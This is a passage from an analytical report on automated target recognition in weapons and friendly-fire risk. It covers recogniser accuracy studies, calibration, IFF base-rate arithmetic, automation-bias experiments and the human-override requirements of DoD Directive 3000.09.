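Unlike the Patriot's 2003 software, a learned recogniser has no written criteria. Its developers give a neural network many labelled examples and adjust the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

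*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, divides the work into detection and classification. To classify an object, the network computes a raw score, z, for every class in its training data. Software usually converts these scores into values between zero and one that add up to one:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a recogniser with three classes scores a picture 0.89 for T-72 tank, 0.08 for Leopard 2 tank and 0.03 for truck. The highest score, 0.89, is the recogniser's confidence. If a commander has set the alert threshold at 0.80, the system raises an alert, but with a threshold of 0.95 it would not.

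The formula always divides a total of one among the three trained classes. A tractor belongs to none of them, but it still gets a value for each, and one of those values may be high. None of the classes is "enemy", so somebody has to add a list of the types that the weapon should treat as hostile.

Testers study a neural network by changing its input and seeing how its answers change. Nobody can read its millions or billions of numbers the way investigators can read written rules that have failed, as the RAF Board did when it judged the Patriot's missile criteria too broad.

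### Naming military vehicles

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested how well CLIP-type models recognise 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 and the Leopard 2 (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). These models learn from captioned internet images and can match a new picture to a written label without further training. The researchers collected about 50 public photographs of each vehicle type. Two of the original CLIP models named 34.8 percent of the clear test photographs correctly, while the largest newer model named 88.5 percent correctly.

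The team then covered part of each picture with grey shapes that imitated rain, snow, fence-like bars or the edge of a building. With about 80 percent of the picture covered, the score of a mid-sized model fell from 81 percent on clear pictures by about 22 points with the bars and 60 with the rain. Many small gaps lowered the score more than a few large ones. Grey streaks are a rough stand-in for real rain, and the team ran each test once, with about 30 test pictures per vehicle.

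Extra training on the military photographs raised one model's accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 percent but barely improved its accuracy in snow. Its robustness score in snow, the share of clear-picture accuracy that remains when averaged over every level of snow, fell from 54 to 36 percent. Multiplying clear-picture accuracy by this score gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent before the extra training and 32 percent after it. An army that tested the model only in good weather would have missed how little it improved in snow.

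Even a recogniser with a perfect score on this test could mark a coalition partner's vehicles for attack if the enemy used the same type. In a hypothetical scenario in Small Wars Journal, a recogniser labels an allied T-72 as hostile with 89 percent confidence, a figure invented for the scenario. If 20 of the 100 T-72s in an area belong to an ally, a system that identifies every tank correctly but lists T-72s as hostile will mark all 20 for attack. Better training on vehicle types can't fix this, because the system already identifies the type correctly. The same problem arises when both sides fly the same model of commercial drone.

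Finding the vehicle is also hard. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The developers had trained the detectors on civilian images, and the footage was not public, so it could not have been in the training data. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles and label each as one or the other.

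The best detector approached an average precision of 30 percent. This measure combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right, so the figure doesn't mean that it found 30 of every 100 vehicles. A report counts as right only if its box fits the object closely enough. Further training on civilian drone footage improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. But all the air footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so differences in place and weather may explain part of the gap between the two views. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training data.

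### New places and gaps in the library

Software that recognises vehicles in images can score well on tests while making little use of the vehicle itself. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, showed this with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images of the ground through cloud and darkness. MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, has been the field's main benchmark for over 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1 percent of its test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide, and trained the network again. It still identified 73.3 percent, when guessing would have got 10 percent. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differed enough for the network to tell the types apart. Other researchers had reported this problem in 2004 and 2005, but the benchmark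 stayed in use.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger benchmark, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest settings. It scored 96.8 percent on images from those settings that he had kept out of training, but 22.8 percent on the three cluttered settings. When he blanked out the ground in both the training and test images, the score in the cluttered settings rose to 30.8 percent, so the ground had caused some of the errors. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points, so most of the loss must have some other cause. Using a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem either.

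This is one researcher's preprint, and the exact percentages for civilian cars and vans won't carry over to tanks. The code is public, so others can check the results, but they can't check those based on the Dutch photographs or the French and Norwegian footage.

Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky, where there is little clutter, but not among rubble, wrecks and civilians. Shaya's results fit Ramos's claim about the ground. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns are a reason to doubt his claim about the air, since both happened in the kind of airspace he considers easier.

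The software in Project Maven, which the American military started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, had trouble in unfamiliar places. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, said that the first deployment site had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. He considered the first five days essential for adjusting the software. According to the American national security law publication Lawfare, more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The software also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian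 tanks that had lost their turrets. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than a published test.

Maven has changed a lot since then. It now includes a targeting platform that combines many kinds of data and helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. People can check the software's labels on the same screen. The early failure rates may well be out of date, but CSIS gives no newer ones.

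An unfamiliar viewing angle can reduce accuracy as much as an unfamiliar place. Shaya trained networks on images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per vehicle. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help.

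He then trained the network with images of thirty types of vehicle at two angles and ten types at only one. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified 9 percent of the images showing the ten types at the angle missing from their training, and labeled 89.5 percent as one of the other thirty types. It did better, at 22.4 percent correct, when no type had training images at that angle. Shaya thinks the network had learned to treat the look of the angle itself as a sign that the vehicle was one of the thirty.

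An army can photograph its own tanks from every side, and it may have good images of the enemy's. Its image library is more likely to lack some views of a new ally's vehicles, and in that case the recogniser would tend to mistake them for something else, possibly something hostile. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes that software compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the angles in the library and pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large.

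The network in that experiment had no "none of these" option, but developers can add one. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes a system that identifies drones by their radio signals and is meant to put any untrained type into an extra "unknown" class. The traditional method is simpler. It rejects whatever scores below a threshold, on the assumption that unfamiliar objects score low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that this is hard to do well because the things a system was never trained on are so varied that no sample can represent them, and some will score high. Even a correct "unknown" label won't protect a friendly jet if the rules of engagement treat unknown aircraft as hostile.

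### Camouflage and deception

Camouflage was once made to fool human eyes, but researchers now also design patterns to defeat software. *AdvTiles* (2026) tested printed clothing on people indoors and outdoors, and the clothing defeated a person detector more than 90 percent of the time from most directions. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect on the detector. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto model vehicles and photographed them with a smartphone. The patterns clearly reduced the detector's confidence, and in simulation they also worked against detectors they had not been designed for.

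Both experiments made objects harder to detect, but neither made a friend look like an enemy. That would be harder for an adversary to arrange because he would have to alter vehicles he doesn't control. He might instead corrupt the training data, or copy the appearance of friendly vehicles until gunners stopped believing the friendly label. Small Wars Journal recommends that testers try both kinds of attack before a system enters service, and that they have the authority to block a system that fails.

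Patterns that hide troops from enemy drones may also hide them from their own side's recognisers. A friendly drone that has found an enemy position would then have no sign that friendly soldiers are next to that position.

### What a confidence score is worth

A confidence of 92 percent ought to mean that the recogniser is right 92 times in 100. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a network calibrated when its confidence matches its actual accuracy. To measure the mismatch, researchers usually sort test answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gap in each group, weighted by size:

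Expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a recogniser gives 100 answers with an average confidence of 92 percent and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 22 points. Developers can often reduce this error by dividing all the raw scores by a constant chosen on test data, which lowers the network's confidence. The correction works for objects like the ones in that test data. If Shaya's network had kept an average confidence of 97 percent in the cluttered settings, where it was right 23 percent of the time, it would have been overconfident by about 74 points. He writes of "confident" misidentifications, but his results count labels and don't include the confidence scores, so readers can't tell how far confidence fell.

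The formula uses the absolute value of the error, so a recogniser that is 22 points too confident gets the same result as one that is 22 points too cautious. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that separates overconfidence from underconfidence, based on methods from target tracking. They consider underconfidence likely to be safer, though it makes a system overly cautious. For a weapon, whether it is safer depends on how the weapon treats doubtful targets. Underconfidence about a "hostile" label makes it hold fire, but if it spares only aircraft it can positively identify as friendly, underconfidence about that label leads it to shoot at friendly aircraft.

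### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Even a very accurate recogniser can raise mostly false alarms when enemies are rare. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks. Assume that the software classifies each sortie once and detects all nine missiles. Then:

Share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + false-alarm rate × 41,000)

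The real false-alarm rates are not public, so the rates used here are invented. If the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it raises about 41 false alarms. Adding the 9 real alarms makes 50, so only 18 percent of alarms are real, even though the software is right about 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft. If it mistakes one in 10,000, there are about 4 false alarms, and about 69 percent of all alarms are real.

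Assuming one classification per sortie is generous, since the Defense Science Board estimated millions of possible observations. If the software classified each aircraft 25 times, with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of error each time, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and only 8 percent of alarms would be real. Successive looks at the same jet aren't independent, so the true figure would lie between 8 and 69 percent. Assuming that the system detects all nine missiles is also generous, because the easiest way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, which eventually makes the system miss a missile.

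Hawley counted two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements, but that count includes only cases where the system fired. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft the software labelled as missiles for a few seconds before it corrected itself or a crew held fire.

The mix of friends and enemies also affects calibration. Suppose developers calibrate a recogniser on test data that is half missiles and half aircraft, and it gives a 99 percent probability that an object is a missile. Because the test data was evenly split, that score means the evidence favours a missile by 99 to 1. In 2003, when friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one, the same evidence would give a probability of only about 2 percent. The recogniser's score would still be 99 percent unless somebody adjusted it for the new mix.

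### Adding IFF and position reports

The obvious remedy is to give the recogniser information that doesn't depend on a target's appearance. A valid IFF reply can cancel a false alarm, as can a position report showing a friendly unit at that location. Both also help with the allied T-72, which image training can't do.

The table continues the example, with one false alarm per 1,000 sorties before any check. It assumes that 4 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF, that missiles never answer, and that a reply always cancels the alarm. These numbers are also invented.

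| Situation | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 41 | 18% |
| Recogniser with working IFF | 1.6 | 85% |
| The same, but allies with incompatible IFF fly a tenth of the sorties | 5.6 | 62% |
| The same, but jamming blocks all replies | 41 | 18% |

Adding working IFF helps more than making the recogniser ten times more accurate. But this depends on the two systems failing separately, and they failed together on the Tornado. If the recogniser made all its mistakes on aircraft with dead transponders, an IFF check would cancel none of the 41 false alarms.

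Incompatible equipment shifts the danger onto particular people. In the third row, allied aircraft make up only a tenth of the traffic but account for nearly three quarters of the remaining false alarms. The overall figure of 62 percent would look like a moderate decline to a commander, but an allied pilot would be about as likely to set off a false alarm as if nobody had installed IFF.

Jamming blocks every friend's reply at once. A system that uses replies only to cancel alarms then returns to the error rate it had without them. One that counts silence as a sign of hostility does even worse, because every friend is now silent. Its designers need to make it detect jamming and ignore silence until the jamming stops.

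Position reports have some protection against brief jamming because they don't require an answer at the moment of attack. Maven's targeting platform shows friendly forces in the same interface as the software's detections, according to CSIS. But the reports go out of date, since a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves more than 800 metres in a minute. Jammed satellite navigation can also make a fresh report wrong.

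Any transmission can also reveal the sender's position. A patrol close to the enemy may therefore set its radio to receive only. It can still see where other units are and avoid firing on them, but they can't see the patrol. So a map of friendly forces gives the least protection to the units that most need to hide. Safe return corridors, which the Defense Science Board recommended for aircraft, don't require aircraft to transmit as they return, but every battery has to know about the corridors and its software has to take them into account. The Tornado was keeping to the published heights and speeds when it was shot down.

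More sources of information don't help much if the same misunderstanding can affect them all. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos had radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all pointing to an approaching enemy. He authorised them to fire, and the mistake left two of his own Rangers wounded.

### Error rates that nobody publishes

None of these tests measured how often a weapon in service mistakes a friend for an enemy, and for most combat systems no such figure is public. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reported problems from a test of one version of the Patriot's software but put the details in a classified April 2013 report. An enemy who knew which aircraft a Patriot tends to misidentify could imitate them, so there is good reason for secrecy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking claims that a system is more accurate than a human crew.

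Even officials with access may have less information than before. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, writes that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its agency-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

A published error rate would also go out of date. In that Patriot test, the new software performed better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others. Retraining a learned recogniser can have the same effect, so an error rate measured before an update may not apply after it.

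## What experiments show about people supervising automated weapons

An operator who does not know a weapon's error rate has to judge from experience how far to trust it. To veto a mistaken shot, the operator must notice the machine's error and act before it fires. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to act but did not notice anything wrong. In the Gettysburg's carrier group, people noticed the mistake, but no order to stop came in time.

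### Following a machine that is wrong

Researchers call it "misuse" when people rely on an aid that is wrong and "disuse" when they ignore one that is right. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) measured both in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students worked either alone or with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The misuse rate was 27 percent and the disuse rate was 13 percent. Misuse was more common than disuse even with the least accurate aid.

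The students only had to spot soldiers and did not decide whether to shoot them. Suppose, though, that weapon operators also accept 27 percent of an aid's wrong answers and reject 13 percent of its right ones. If the aid is right 90 times in 100, they will make about 3 errors by following it and 12 by overruling it. If it is right only 60 times in 100, they will make about 11 by following it and 8 by overruling it. So the better the aid, the larger the share of errors that come from wrongly overruling it. Some of those errors are friendly fire, since an operator who overrules a correct "friendly" label may shoot at his own side.

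Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the usual explanation for misuse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents saw pictures of ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. An adviser then usually recommended an answer, and respondents could keep their own or change it. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

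People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's background from a short quiz, their experience with programming and AI applications, and how much they had heard about the subject. The predicted rate of changing was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

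Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is little data for the top of that scale. A bigger problem is that the rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to take advice more than automation bias. Taking advice was also often reasonable, because respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, in practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden. Respondents who got no practice answers right later changed their answers on an algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

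An appendix to the study separates good changes from bad ones. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, those with little AI background went from wrong to right in about half of the changes that mattered, and those with a lot did so in nearly 70 percent. The advice was right about half the time, so the group with little background did no better than if it had followed advice at random. The appendix gives better evidence than the curve does that knowing about AI helps people pick out the machine's mistakes.

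### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, three years after that survey, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The paper's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice from an AI 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, with margins of error that do not overlap.

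Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training is a likely reason for the gap between them and the civilians, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets started out better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. But the cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered before AI tools became so familiar.

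The cadets may also have been more reluctant to change their minds. They changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians did, and they resisted advice from human analysts about as much as advice from algorithms. Someone who rarely takes advice will rarely follow a machine's bad advice, even if they are poor at spotting its errors.

There is some evidence that the cadets were selective and not just stubborn. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description didn't predict accuracy in the experiment, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In service, an operator may have little besides such a description to go on, and it may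 be wrong if it dates from before the last software update.

### Shooting with an imperfect aid

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports an earlier experiment in which soldiers at a US Army range in Maryland fired live rounds with an unreliable identification aid. Twelve military police shot at pop-up targets. Each scenario had ten hostile and five friendly targets, distinguished by their camouflage pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, with the darkest setting close to dusk. Their rifles carried a simulated aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time.

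The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot. Darkness also affected this number, and the size of the aid's effect depended on how well the soldiers could see. Neither reliability nor darkness had a statistically significant effect on how many hostile targets the soldiers missed, but with only twelve soldiers, Kogler could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

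A real aid of this kind sends a laser query from the rifle, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. As with IFF on aircraft, a target that doesn't answer is not necessarily an enemy. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian military research project in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied how much people rely on such a device. They first defined over-reliance using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence.

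The method starts with two rates: the share of enemies that a participant shoots (the hit rate) and the share of friends (the false-alarm rate). Sensitivity, or how well the participant tells them apart, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The other quantity is the response bias, which is how much evidence the participant requires before shooting. If correct decisions earn no reward and only the errors have costs, the best threshold is

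β = (friends / enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

If friends outnumber enemies three to one and shooting a friend is twice as bad as sparing an enemy, then β is 6, so a soldier should shoot only when the evidence is at least six times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. A soldier who shoots at every silent target on weaker evidence is relying on the device too much.

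According to Bryant, participants tended to trust an aid they believed to be reliable and to use an aid they trusted. But they estimated its reliability poorly, and their estimates did not closely match how much they relied on it. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust in the aid and their use of it became appropriate. That is an encouraging result for such a simple remedy, but the remedy requires a true figure. A learned recogniser's accuracy varies so much from place to place that a single average could mislead an operator as much as having no figure at all.

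The same Canadian project also found signs that people's judgment can fail in the same circumstances as the machine's. In one experiment, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. When their briefing warned of a threat, they reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at finding the real ones. They were also slightly more likely to misidentify friendly or neutral people as hostile, though Bryant describes that effect as marginal.

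In another experiment, participants shot more friendly soldiers when those soldiers might have a conspicuous feature that normally marked the enemy. An allied T-72 has such a feature. If recognition software labels that tank hostile, a supervisor may make the same mistake for the same reason, and the human check then adds very little.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

People can also lose trust in a reliable machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn cite found that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. Suppose a crew sees 50 missile alarms and only 9 are real, as in the earlier calculation for the 2003 war. If the crew learns to dismiss every alarm, it will be right 41 times but will let all 9 missiles through.

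Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example, saying that the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. This is less certain than they suggest. Ding thinks the crew may have asked about a track number that by then belonged to a different aircraft, in which case they never received the correct identification.

Signal detection theory explains why training people to be more suspicious can backfire. Suppose an operator shoots 84 percent of enemies and 16 percent of friends. This gives a d′, which measures how well the operator can tell the two apart, of 2. Training then teaches the operator to demand more evidence before shooting, but d′ stays the same. If the share of friends shot falls to 7 percent, the share of enemies shot falls to 69 percent, so the operator misses almost twice as many enemies as before. If better information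 instead raises d′ to 3, the operator can shoot 93 percent of enemies and still only 7 percent of friends.

It is unclear whether this happened to the cadets, who followed bad advice less often than the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other. But the 45 percent seems to include trials in which people had already answered correctly and kept their answer, and so did not reject the advice. The civilians had 1,592 easier trials with AI advice, and by design the advice was correct in about half of them, or some 800. The researchers count 718 of these as rejections. Even by guessing, the civilians should have been right on roughly half of their first answers. Excluding the trials in which they kept a correct answer would lower the rate, and the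 rate might then differ between the two groups.

### Noticing in time to act

The aircraft survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, and they knew that every picture needed an answer. None of these experiments tested whether a person can realise without a prompt, after a long quiet watch, that something is wrong, as a Patriot operator must. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

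Survey respondents also gave their own answer first, and it stood unless they changed it. A distracted or undecided person would therefore have rejected the machine's advice in the survey, but would let a weapon with a human on the loop fire. So the cadets' 8.3 percent could well be too low for a crew that has only a veto.

The machines in these experiments were also wrong much more often than a weapon in service should be, about half the time in the aircraft survey and 40 percent of the time in Kogler's worse condition. People would not necessarily make fewer mistakes with a better machine. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has rarely seen a system fail has had little practice in doubting it. The cadets in the aircraft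 survey also had little at stake, because they received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course for completing it, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly.

Survey respondents had only 7 or 10 seconds, but their task was simple because they judged a single still picture and had nothing else to watch. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated weapon must also find the right track, work out what the system is about to do and reach the control that stops it. If the operator has 15 seconds to object, as in the earlier example of a ship under attack, and the judgment alone takes 10, only 5 seconds remain for everything else. Using an identification aid does not necessarily add to the delay. Kogler was surprised to find that the identification system caused no practical increase in the time soldiers took to fire.

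One person supervising many vehicles can also run out of time to make decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that each armed drone requires a decision once every five minutes on average and each decision takes 10 seconds. Ten drones would keep the supervisor busy for a third of the time, and thirty would leave no time to spare.

Averages like these also understate the workload at the worst moments, because an attack tends to require several decisions at once. If three drones request a decision at the same moment and each allows 15 seconds, a supervisor who takes 10 seconds per decision will finish only the first in time, since the second would take until 20 seconds. If the supervisor has only a veto, the other two drones will fire at targets nobody has checked. If the drones need approval to fire, those two will hold fire, and two attackers may get through.

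### Which designs researchers have tried

In the rifle experiments, the device only gave advice, and the soldier approved each shot by pulling the trigger. None of the experiments gave participants a weapon that would fire after a countdown unless they stopped it, so they provide no direct evidence on whether people catch more errors when they have to approve a shot or when they can only veto it. A countdown would show operators how long they had left, but it might also push them to decide before they had finished checking.

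In the Canadian project, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared displays showing soldiers how reliable the rifle device was. Bryant reports that participants told friend from enemy better when a graphic dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when one display combined its answer and reliability than when the two appeared separately. Changing how people activated the device, or the form of its answer, affected how much they trusted it but generally not how much they relied on it.

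A display of this kind can only be as accurate as the number it is based on. The experimenters knew the true reliability because they had set it themselves. If the display instead used the confidence score of an overconfident recogniser, the graphic would stay bright and whole even when the recogniser was wrong, and the operator would have more reason to trust the wrong answer than without the display.

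Explanations of a machine's answer can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti on this point. The designs that work best make people question the output and verify it independently. An operator needs time and a separate source of information to do that, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either.

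## What the rules require of override and shutdown

Designers of American autonomous weapons have to give operators a way to switch them off, but no rule sets how much time or information an operator must have to do so. The main requirements are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or make exceptions without Congress's approval. It covers guided munitions that select their own targets, but not mines, unarmed drones or cyber weapons.

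The general rule in U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, a commander can exercise that judgment hours before an attack by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on and what it may hit.

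### What a weapon must be able to do

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy enemy radars inside a ten-kilometre square within twenty minutes. When the time runs out, the drone has to stop or get further input from its operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, it can't get that input and has to stop. During the twenty minutes, it needs neither permission nor a link. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intended the search to last all day and cover a whole province could also comply.

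A limit of this kind would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew's missile hit the target they had aimed at, when and where they expected.

Weapons must also be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", though the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of unintended engagements. An off-switch that acts too late to prevent the first mistaken shot can still limit the consequences by preventing more.

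The operator's controls must be readily understandable, give "transparent feedback on system status", and come with clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". According to the directive, one way to make controls understandable is to show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown of April 2003 needed that information.

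A procedure for deactivating a weapon doesn't guarantee that the weapon stops in time. The directive sets no time limit for stopping it, and doesn't require a separate circuit that works if the main software fails or a missile that can receive an abort command in flight. It also can't ensure that anyone uses the procedure, as the delay in the Gettysburg's carrier group showed.

The directive's strictest language on stopping a weapon is in its glossary. It defines an operator-supervised weapon (one with a human on the loop) as a weapon whose operators can step in and end engagements, even after a system failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Because this is only a definition, the directive does not forbid a weapon that lacks such a control. That weapon doesn't count as operator-supervised, so its developers lose the exemptions from senior review that depend on the label. The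 definition also allows some damage before the operator succeeds. That may be reasonable for a weapon that could go on to attack a whole formation, but when the target is a single returning jet, the first hit does all the damage.

### Testing the safeguards

The directive requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. When engineers change the software of a weapon in service, testers must confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". An off-switch is presumably one of those features, though the directive doesn't list them.

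New operating states call for extra tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may call for retesting the whole system. The Patriot launchers made such a transition in April 2003, when they went from standby to ready, and testing standby alone would not have revealed its danger.

The 2023 version added some requirements suited to machine-learning software. The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require new tests, because recognition software can lose accuracy in unfamiliar places. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

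The new version also gives the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, more discretion over tests of weapons already in service. The 2012 version required a regression test after any software change, repeating earlier tests to check that the update had broken nothing. The new version calls for "appropriate" testing as the office directs. If the Brennan Center is right that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing, that discretion may lead to fewer tests.

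### Senior review and the ways around it

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check the weapon against the requirements on time, area, controls and testing, and confirm that lawyers have reviewed it. At the first review they also check that its design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets". The directive doesn't mention friendly forces or IFF by name, so friendly forces have to count as non-targets.

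Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode are exempt from the senior review, as are weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The most important exemption for friendly fire covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided the weapons target equipment and not people. Ships' automatic guns and a Patriot battery guarding an air base seem to fit this description. So the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrew by automated misidentification can enter service without the three officials' approval. Its developers still have to meet the directive's rules on controls and testing, and officials have to document why it is exempt.

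In cases of "urgent military need", any one of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver does not cover the underlying policy, so critics who call the requirements waivable are right only about the review. A weapon with a waiver must still stop or get an answer from an operator when it exceeds its limits, and its operators must still have procedures for deactivating it. But without the review, no senior official has to check that the weapon's developers have met these requirements.

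Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviewers are because they can't tell whether the reviewers have approved or stopped any dangerous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

### What changed from 2012

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
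|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| When a weapon can't keep to them | Stop, or "seek" operator input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed platforms and bases | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
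| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

On a literal reading, a weapon could "seek" input by sending a message that nobody answered, and the change to "obtain" closes that gap. The change to the waiver is smaller than it looks, because another paragraph of the 2023 version requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

The missing rule on communications is more significant. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required designers to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could finish an attack that its operator had ordered before the link failed, but it could not choose a new target.

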